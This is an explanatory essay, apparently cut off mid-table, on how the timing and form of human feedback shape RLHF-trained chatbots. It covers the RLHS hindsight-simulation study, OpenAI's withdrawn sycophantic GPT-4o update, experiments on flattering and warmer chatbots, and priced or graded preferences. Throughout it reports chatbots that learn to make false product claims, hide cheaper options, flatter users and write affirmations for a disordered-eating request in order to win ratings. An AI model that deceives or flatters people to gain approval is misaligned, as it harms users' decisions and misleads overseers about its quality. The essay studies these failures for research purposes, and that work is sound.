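If raters knew what happened to someone who followed a chatbot's advice, they might choose differently, and a model trained on their choices might give better advice. Raters give foresight feedback before they know how the advice turned out, and hindsight feedback after they see the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on each kind and measured how well the customers did. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge.

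### Why early feedback rewards false hope

The value of advice usually depends on what the user does next and what comes of it. A rater who judges straight away has to predict both, and the answer she is judging influences her prediction. Liang and colleagues make this precise with two definitions. Let s be the user's real situation, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) the average result for someone in situation s who acts on state of mind z. Then

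foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the user's own beliefs

hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from a source that the answer cannot influence

The user's beliefs affect both values because she acts on them. The foresight value also depends on what situation she thinks she is in. A model can therefore raise the foresight value either by leading her to a better decision or by making the same decision look more promising.

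In one of the study's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K (very high) resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. An honest chatbot tells her so and she buys nothing, an outcome worth 0. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback tells her that two of them are 8K, so she buys the cheaper one, expecting an outcome worth 1 but getting one worth −1. If she compares the two chatbots immediately, the dishonest one leads by 1 point, and under the Bradley-Terry model she prefers it 73% of the time. If she compares them after unpacking the television, the dishonest one trails by 1 point and she prefers it 27% of the time.

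Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever wins comparisons. In this case a false claim wins, so the model can learn to make it without intending to deceive. Liang and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone tries to maximise it. They add on the project page for *RLHS* that an answer can influence a rater's emotions as well as her beliefs. The longer answer about the tablets might do so without saying anything false, because it is comforting to read that dizziness usually passes.

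### A simulated shop

The main experiment simulated an online shop. Each customer needed a particular feature and chose among three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. The chatbot's product list usually showed which products had the feature, but customers had to ask the chatbot. In some scenarios they couldn't see the prices either.

At this stage a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and no people took part. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and then chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. For hindsight feedback, it was shown information about the outcome before choosing between the shops. Partial hindsight included only whether its own purchase had the feature, while full hindsight included all the information about the outcome.

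The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models small enough to train on a single graphics card. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each, and used 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. They trained some versions with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly generates answers and makes those with high reward-model scores more likely. The published paper (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

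The researchers checked whether customers were better off by calculating a "true utility" from the purchase and the product list, without asking the customer. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, wants to pay as little as possible, and could get one for $900.

| What the customer does | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a 4K television | −1 |
| Buys the cheapest 8K television, at $900 | 1 |
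| Buys another 8K television, at $1,200 | 900 / 1,200 = 0.75 |

If the customer doesn't care about price, any 8K television scores 1. The measure is crude, since a mistake scores −1 however much it costs the customer. But it is cardinal and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the conversation, so it is a useful check on what the comparisons reward.

### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

As training on immediate feedback continued, customers' satisfaction rose steadily and their true utility fell below zero. The first version of *RLHS* (2025) reports the final averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from five points to a range of −1 to 1.

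| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 out of 5. Customers score below zero only if they buy a product without the required feature, and none scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought such a product. Telling raters to reward accuracy does little good when they can't check it. The simulated customer was told to give the top rating only for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", and it still gave that rating nearly every time.

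*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also reports experiments in which rater approval rose but correctness did not.

PPO led to worse results than DPO when both used immediate feedback. This may be because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps producing new answers and reinforcing those that the reward model scores highly, so it has more chances to produce claims that the reward model overvalues.

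Partial hindsight made the average utility positive under both methods. Showing the judge the outcome of one purchase produced most of the improvement, since full hindsight added only about 0.05. The chatbots were still only modestly useful, because a customer who bought nothing would score 0 and the average was 0.18. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, since nobody can score above 0 when no product on sale has the required feature.

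Liang and colleagues say that hindsight training kept satisfaction high, but in these averages satisfaction is much lower than under immediate feedback. A developer who judged the chatbots by satisfaction would have chosen the one that did customers the most harm.

### What partial hindsight leaves out

A customer who learns only about her own purchase can't tell whether she missed a better one. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Two models have the racks, one at $950 and one at $770, and the list doesn't specify whether a third, at $584, has them. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight tells her that only the $950 model meets her requirement, and she buys it.

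If the third model lacks the racks, her utility is 770 / 950, or 0.81. She would learn that her dishwasher has adjustable racks and be satisfied, so her feedback wouldn't penalise the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper model. Hindsight removed the incentive to lie about the feature, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices.

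Real outcomes also don't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If the man carries on with his tablets and falls, he won't find out whether calling his doctor would have prevented it. If he doesn't fall, he may credit advice that made no difference. One person's hindsight feedback shows only what followed the advice, so a developer needs many comparable cases to estimate what the advice caused.

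### Effects outside the shop

Training on shop conversations also changed how the models answered unrelated questions. Liang and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. In the version they used, the model picks between one true and one false answer. Models trained on hindsight feedback did better than the original models, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse. This held for both Llama models, with DPO and with PPO.

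The published paper adds results on HaluEval, which tests for made-up facts, and TrustLLM, a broader set of trustworthiness tests. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained models consistently did better than the comparison models, even though they had been trained on only one task.

These results suggest that the models learned something more general than which televisions to recommend. Their willingness to assert things without evidence could have increased or decreased, which would affect answers on any subject. But multiple-choice tests don't involve a user who acts on the answer, so they can't show whether hindsight training on shopping advice would improve medical advice.

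### Two hundred human customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight. The researchers chose ten shopping scenarios at random and assigned ten people to each chatbot in each scenario. Participants could ask about the feature or the price and received replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service.

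Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the two chatbots almost identical first ratings, although the chatbots' effects on customers were very different. The researchers found a significant correlation between a participant's first rating and her true utility for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. An early rating can therefore be informative about one model and nearly useless about another, depending on whether training has taught the model to create false expectations.

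Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false claims was 80% for the first chatbot and zero for the second. People seem to have been harder to please than the simulated customers, who rated the Llama-2 chatbots trained on immediate feedback close to 5. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the simulation may have exaggerated how easily people are deceived.

The differences are large, and the paper reports that they are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. However, participants who asked the same chatbot the same question in the same scenario got the same prepared reply, so the study tested ten sets of replies per chatbot. That is a small sample of what each chatbot could say, and any calculation that treats the 200 participants as independent overstates the certainty of the results.

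Participants in this study tested chatbots that had already learned from a simulated rater. To check that rater, Liang and colleagues ran another study in which 30 people in each of ten scenarios talked to two shops' chatbots and chose the better shop. The simulated rater agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases and refusals matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a rater whose true rate of agreement was 74% would still match every majority about one time in 20. The check also compares the simulated rater with majorities, so it doesn't measure how well the rater represents individuals who disagree with them.

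### How long to wait, and for whose outcome

Some consequences take longer to appear than others, so a developer has to decide when to ask for feedback. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees the first N steps of an outcome can misjudge the difference in total value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results for a single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts than the one before. If each step is a day, a day's result lies between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the largest possible error is 18 for a judgement on the first day (N = 0, as in ordinary RLHF), 0.76 after 30 days and 0.03 after 60.

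The proof assumes that the rater values what she sees exactly as the user would, apart from random noise, and that she adds up the days correctly. If people judge an episode mainly by how it ended, waiting longer doesn't remove the error. The proof also assumes that knowing an outcome is enough to value it, which matters more for the broader complaint about RLHF.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be unethical to let people fall to improve a chatbot. The people who fare worst may also be the least likely to answer a questionnaire. Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating outcomes with a language model. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's answer, its mistakes don't depend on that answer, so training can't reward the chatbot for influencing them.

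This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the simulator's errors remain. In the earlier example, where one man in five has a serious problem, the phone call scores 9 and "carry on as normal" averages 8. A simulator that made only one case in 20 serious would raise that average to 9.5, and the wrong advice would score higher. The first version of *RLHS* describes the hindsight information as ground truth, which the product list can supply in a shop, but medicine has no such list. A rater who saw one simulated man at a time could also underestimate rare harms, as people in laboratory experiments do when they learn from experience.

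### Better outcomes can still lose comparisons

Even accurate hindsight can mislead a developer who records only which outcome was better. In the example of the five men, "carry on as normal" can win most comparisons even though the phone call is better on average.

The same problem could arise in the shop. Suppose the $584 dishwasher has a 70% chance of having adjustable racks. In hindsight, recommending it would be better than recommending the $770 model 70% of the time. But its average utility is only 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), while the $770 model averages 0.83 because it always has the racks and costs at most $186 more than necessary.

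Hindsight feedback therefore works better with scores than with pairwise comparisons when an option usually turns out slightly better than the alternative but occasionally much worse. In such cases, judges need both to see the outcomes and to report how much better or worse they are.

### Other training on outcomes

Some training, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses outcomes without a judge. Wen and colleagues tried a similar approach after finding that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators of wrong answers. They rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test.

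Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training did not reward the model for explaining itself well, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. The shopping experiment differs because the outcome depends on what the customer decides. Accurate advice that fails to convince the customer leads to a poor purchase, so hindsight feedback rewards the chatbot for being clear as well as right.

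Earlier theoretical work by Leon Lang and colleagues showed how RLHF could reward deception when a rater sees only part of what an assistant has done. Liang and colleagues distinguish this from the problem they study, in which a rater could see an entire conversation and still mispredict what the user will do and how it will turn out. Showing the rater more of the assistant's work solves the first problem but may not solve the second.

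More recently, in *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use hindsight to train language models as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. They work back from an outcome to the actions behind it, which is a different problem from correcting a rater's expectations. An agent's task may also have a clear test of success, whereas the man with the tablets has to decide for himself whether a month of mild dizziness was acceptable.

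### Reading about an outcome and bearing it

The rater whose feedback improved the chatbots was a language model, which had no money to lose and would never use the products. Its comparisons still led to much better purchases once it was given a sentence of text describing how the last one had turned out. This is evidence against the strong claim that only a judge who bears the consequences can give useful feedback. In this task, the harm came from missing information, which text could supply.

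The task suited text, though, because whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to state. Learning it also exposes the chatbot's lie, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the rater needed to know the consequence or would have done as well with a fact-check before the purchase. A fact-check might not be enough in the man's case, because he may fall even if it's true that the dizziness usually passes.

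The results are also limited because the researchers used two chatbots far smaller than today's leading assistants and trained them on a narrow task. A larger model might be better at raising false hopes, or it might keep more of the honesty it had learned in other training. Finding out whether deployed assistants show the same pattern requires observing them.

Nobody in the experiments had to live with the outcome of a purchase. The human participants were paid $1.10 for about five minutes' work, and the researchers told them which feature they needed. They read that the television was the wrong one, but they didn't lose a thousand dollars or have to return it.

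For a fall, this difference could matter even if everyone knew the facts. The earlier rater scored a bad fall 6 out of 10 instead of 0, while a rater who has lived through a fall scores it correctly. If both see how each of the five men fared, both prefer "carry on as normal" in the four harmless cases and the phone call in the serious one. Because their choices are identical, training on hindsight comparisons would give the same model whichever of them did the rating. If they gave scores instead, only the second rater's would lead the developer to the right advice.

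An experiment could separate the two losses by telling two groups the same facts about outcomes but giving only one group a stake in them. Some customers would spend their own money and live with what they bought, while others would read an accurate account of the same purchases. The researchers would train a separate chatbot on each group's scores and compare how well new customers did with each. If they did equally well, information about consequences would have been enough for that task. If they did better with the chatbot trained on the buyers' scores, the buyers would have had something that the readers did not get from the account.

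## What deployed assistants show

Unlike the customers in the shopping experiments, people who ask ChatGPT for advice live with the results, and many of them also rate its replies. If the man with the tablets clicks thumbs-up, he is rating advice about his own body and history, and he has a stake in the outcome that a contractor lacks. If that were the only problem with contractors' ratings, users' ratings should be the better training signal. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days.

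### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI trained updates to the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data.

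Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares versions by their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use the product. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

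OpenAI already had ways to look for effects that develop slowly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by OpenAI and MIT that measured participants' loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use of a chatbot. However, OpenAI had not made its research on emotional reliance part of the checks an update must pass.

Users noticed the change quickly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item that cites Bloomberg, reports that a user pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI said that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and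 urged impulsive actions.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback.

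### Why the cause is uncertain

The incident fits the idea that approval in the moment is a poor guide to what benefits people, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings were to blame. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

Suppose, for example, that a candid reply earns 1 point more reward than a flattering one, and that each of two training changes shifts that gap by 0.6 in favour of the flattering reply. Either change alone would leave the candid reply ahead by 0.4, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, and reinforcement learning would then make flattery more likely. To find out how much the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. Neither account reports such a comparison.

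The incident is also only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons, because a thumbs-up rates a single reply. The A/B test included side-by-side preferences, but OpenAI doesn't report them separately from the other measures.

OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not say where that signal came from. If it came partly from paid raters, then people with no stake in the advice had been restraining a fault that users' own ratings encouraged, which would count against the idea that judges need a stake. Their restraint would be unsurprising, since a stranger has little reason to enjoy praise meant for somebody else. The users had a stake in the advice, but they rated it before they knew how it would turn out.

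### Experiments with flattering advice

Controlled experiments can isolate the effects of flattering advice, which the GPT-4o incident could not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) originally reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

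The study first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The 48% figure leaves out replies that didn't plainly endorse or reject the action, and for half the models that left 885 or fewer of 3,027 replies to count.

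In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of flattering responses, compared with critical ones, on seven-point scales.

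| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

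Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering advice. Yet people rated the flattering advice higher, trusted its source more and were more likely to say they would go back to it.

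Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive, so a developer can't assume that low trust protects a user. Participants also called the flattering model objective about as often as they did the critical one, which suggests that many of them did not recognise the flattery.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. Their memories of what had happened may have made them harder to sway, which would fit the view that a personal history improves judgement. But the experiments also used different kinds of dispute. In the imagined disputes, the forum had blamed the person the participant played, while for the real ones the researchers chose ambiguous situations. Nobody knows which participants were in the wrong in the real disputes, so the third experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgements but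 not that it made them less accurate.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of each effect may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The outcomes were mostly intentions rather than actions, though people do seem to act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships.

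### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering model, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI at all. Those with a model discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

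Participants who used the flattering model felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. At the end they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with others as before. This lower satisfaction was statistically associated with a smaller gap between how well they felt the AI understood them and how well they felt other people did. The gap was 0.56 points with the neutral model and 0.13 with the flattering one.

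The loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. Other feared effects did not appear. The flattering model didn't make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not lead them to blame the other person in a conflict more or to consider that person's perspective less. This fits the suspicion that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical replies, although the two teams asked different questions.

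Ibrahim and colleagues also ran something close to a pairwise comparison. They had 500 people talk briefly to all three models, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering model got 54.6% of the choices, and the other two split the rest fairly evenly. If the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options, people would choose the flattering model over either of the others about 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn to score flattery higher. People who chose the flattering model tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

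### A month with a friendlier model

Like flattery, warmth can have a misleading appeal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied models that behave as if they want a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, showing emotion and confiding in them. They added a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B and varied the vector's strength to make the model warmer or colder in small steps. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

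After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale of 0 to 100. In the first session, relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour over time. A developer who recorded only which kind people found more engaging on average would miss the decline, because the warm models still scored higher after a month.

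Participants grew more attached to the models even as the appeal faded. Every week the researchers asked them how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with relationship-seeking models reported more sadness, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Much of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to their model, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Participants with relationship-seeking models also became more interested in future AI companionship than those with colder models, by about 6 points out of 100.

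Kirk and colleagues then looked for participants who increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, about one more would show the pattern. This is an early warning, not proof of dependency, because the researchers sorted people by the direction of their ratings over time, and chance alone would put some people in the group.

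None of this improved people's wellbeing. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold models was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The trial therefore rules out all but a very small average effect, good or bad, but not serious harm to a few vulnerable people, which an average would hide. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, although the emotional conversations had been more appealing at first.

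### Whether models reshape the values they learn from

Liu claims in *The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment* that once language models are widespread enough to shape how people think, they partly create the values that developers align them to. This can happen only if models change what people value and later models are trained on those changed values.

Experiments support the first part. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own views on policy. The increased interest in AI companionship matches Liu's claim most closely, because it is a change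 in what people want from the systems that developers train on their preferences.

Evidence for the second part is much thinner. Users' ratings of ChatGPT helped train the GPT-4o update, so what users like can affect the next version. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a measurement of whether earlier versions had changed what those users liked. People enjoyed praise before chatbots existed, so ChatGPT may not have given users that preference. To test for a loop, researchers could assign people to different models for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then have everyone compare the same new pairs of responses. A loop would exist if reward models fitted to each group's choices favoured the kind of model that group had been using.

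Even then, it need not have the consequences that Liu describes. Let v be users' average position on some question, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each round of training and use, users move a fraction k of the way towards the position the model expresses. Meanwhile their friends, their work and their own experience pull them a fraction p of the way back towards v₀, the position they would hold without the model. If training always reproduced users' average position exactly, the model would have no effect on that average. Suppose instead that training on approval adds a constant bias b. Then

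v_next = v + k · b − p · (v − v₀)

and v settles where the two pulls balance, at v₀ + k · b / p. With a bias of 10 points, k at 0.05 and p at 0.1, users end up 5 points from where they would otherwise be. If p were zero, they would drift by half a point every round until they reached the end of the scale.

These numbers are invented, but they show that Liu's conclusion that the reference point dissolves holds only if outside influences are very weak. If those influences are strong, the loop shifts people's values by a limited amount, which a developer could estimate by asking people who don't use the model. Ibrahim and colleagues do find one reason for concern, since people who used the flattering model became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, though they didn't see those friends and family any less.

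A model without bias could still do damage by making people more alike. If everyone moved 5% of the way towards the average in each round and nothing pulled them apart, the spread of their views would shrink by about 40% over ten rounds. The average would stay the same, so a developer who fits a single score to everyone's choices might not notice.

### What users reveal after the first click

A contractor judges a response once, while users come back, compare answers over time and complain. OpenAI learned of the fault in GPT-4o within days because it was watching how users reacted. The complaint on its forum identified the problem, which the combined A/B test results had not. OpenAI also observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Negative feedback may therefore be more trustworthy than positive feedback, since people seldom object to a reply for no reason but may approve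 of one because it praises them.

Repeat use of a product is harder to interpret. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to the model that had made them less likely to apologise. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted their model more as they liked it less. A developer who rewards frequent use could encourage either pattern.

Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily, is a better target but still incomplete. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people rated the flattering model as more helpful throughout the three weeks. The harm appeared in their dealings with friends and family, which a survey about the assistant would not cover. Similarly, if the man skips a tablet and has a fall a week later, he may not connect the fall with the advice.

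OpenAI doesn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would give that measure. A year later, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) still describes RLHF systems as learning from feedback that people give at the moment of use. It argues for methods that also account for how people's judgements change after they have followed a model's advice.

OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and Kirk and colleagues note that major developers now offer this. Such a choice gives people a say that comparing pairs of responses does not. But when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of three styles, most picked the flattering one.

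## Training experiments with richer feedback

A user who clicks thumbs-up tells the developer as little as a contractor who picks one of two answers. Neither can say how much better one answer is, or why. Several teams have therefore asked raters for more, or measured something else about them as they chose, and trained models on the result. If the narrower complaint is right that a ranking discards useful information, a model trained on a fuller report should do better. Under the broader complaint, something will still be missing, because a rater who reports more has still only read a text and has nothing at stake.

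### Putting a price on each improvement

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, built a dataset called CardinalPrefs to record strength of preference. Raters saw a prompt with two responses, taken from Chatbot Arena or a public Anthropic dataset, and said how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five raters supplied more than 25,000 judgements. They said that putting a price on the difference took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response.

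To fit a reward model to the payments, the developer minimises a squared error, summed over all the judgements:

loss = Σ ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w )²

Here w is the payment. This loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the payment, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap grows. Suppose a rater would pay $12 to replace the longer answer about the tablets with the one that tells the man to call his doctor, and $1 for a better rhyme in a birthday card. If both gaps are currently 3, the loss is 81 for the tablets and 4 for the rhyme, so training mainly adjusts the scores of the tablet answers. Whitfill and Slocum also derive a version that trains the language model directly, as DPO does.

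When several raters price the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of the amounts they offer. A developer who wants to maximise total value needs that average, but it gives raters who offer large amounts a lot of influence. If four raters each offer $1 and a fifth offers $46, the gap becomes 10. The raters also only said what they would pay, without paying it, so their figures may show the hypothetical bias that economists have measured in shoppers.

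Whitfill and Slocum checked whether the payments were meaningful. In one pair with a high payment (6.34 on the dataset's scale), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low payment (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and one was more formal. A model trained on payments also predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO. That comparison favours the first model because it had learned the scale of the payments, while DPO scores are on a different scale.

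A third check by Whitfill and Slocum is mistaken. They found that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the model's assumption is about random variation in how raters judge a single pair, not about how the size of improvements varies from pair to pair.

### What the payments changed

In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum took two models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. The rater compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model she preferred. Whitfill and Slocum used DPO and the payment method separately to choose a mix of the two models, without training a language model. With so few prompts, DPO in effect favours the model that wins on more of them, while the payment method favours the one with the larger total price.

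The payment method favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. In 12 of these, the rater had no preference between the models, so either choice counted as correct. In the other 36, the payment method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that strength of preference matters when wins and losses conflict. However, a rater who has just priced three improvements may choose a model by adding up her own prices, which would be much harder with thousands of prompts.

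The second experiment did train a language model, Mistral-7B, but replaced the raters with a reward model whose scores served as the true utilities. Training on the exact differences between scores raised the average utility 50% more than training only on which score was higher. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000. These labels had no noise or bias, so the result shows what payments could achieve if people reported their utilities perfectly.

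In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same model on the real payments. The table compares this model with one trained with DPO, on data that neither had seen and on Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's responses beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
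| The same, weighted by importance as Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the payments in training changed which pairs the model got right without increasing the number it got right. It did better where more was at stake and 11 points worse on style. The proofs predict a trade-off of this kind, and a developer who cares about the man's tablets would accept it. But both methods were right on only about half the pairs, and the paper reports no margins of error for these figures. Measuring the gain in payments also partly favours the method that uses them. By Claude's ratings of importance, which are a more independent check, the gain was 3 points.

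### Labels such as "slightly better"

Some developers already collect something between a click and a price. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe how the team behind Meta's Llama 3 had raters grade each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training, the team treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. (The first author is Shang Liu, not the Echo Liu who wrote *The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment*.)

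Liu and colleagues propose to keep every level by turning it into a number Z, the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Slightly better" becomes 0.75 and a tie becomes 0.5. If g is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

loss = −Z · log σ(g) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−g)

When Z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When Z is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where the model predicts that 75% of people would choose the first response.

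They prove that if the labels are right on average, finer grades never make it easier for a reward model to fit noise, and usually make it harder. They also prove that the average loss over unlimited data is the same for graded and plain labels, so both lead to the same reward model. Under this scheme, graded labels reduce the amount of data needed but provide no information that enough plain labels would not. A grade of "slightly better" represents how many people would agree, which need not match how much the choice matters.

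Liu and colleagues ran the experiments without raters. They used a large reward model to estimate the share Z for each pair in a public dataset, generated labels of different grades from these estimates, and trained two small reward models on the labels. The table shows the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of test comparisons, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
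|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
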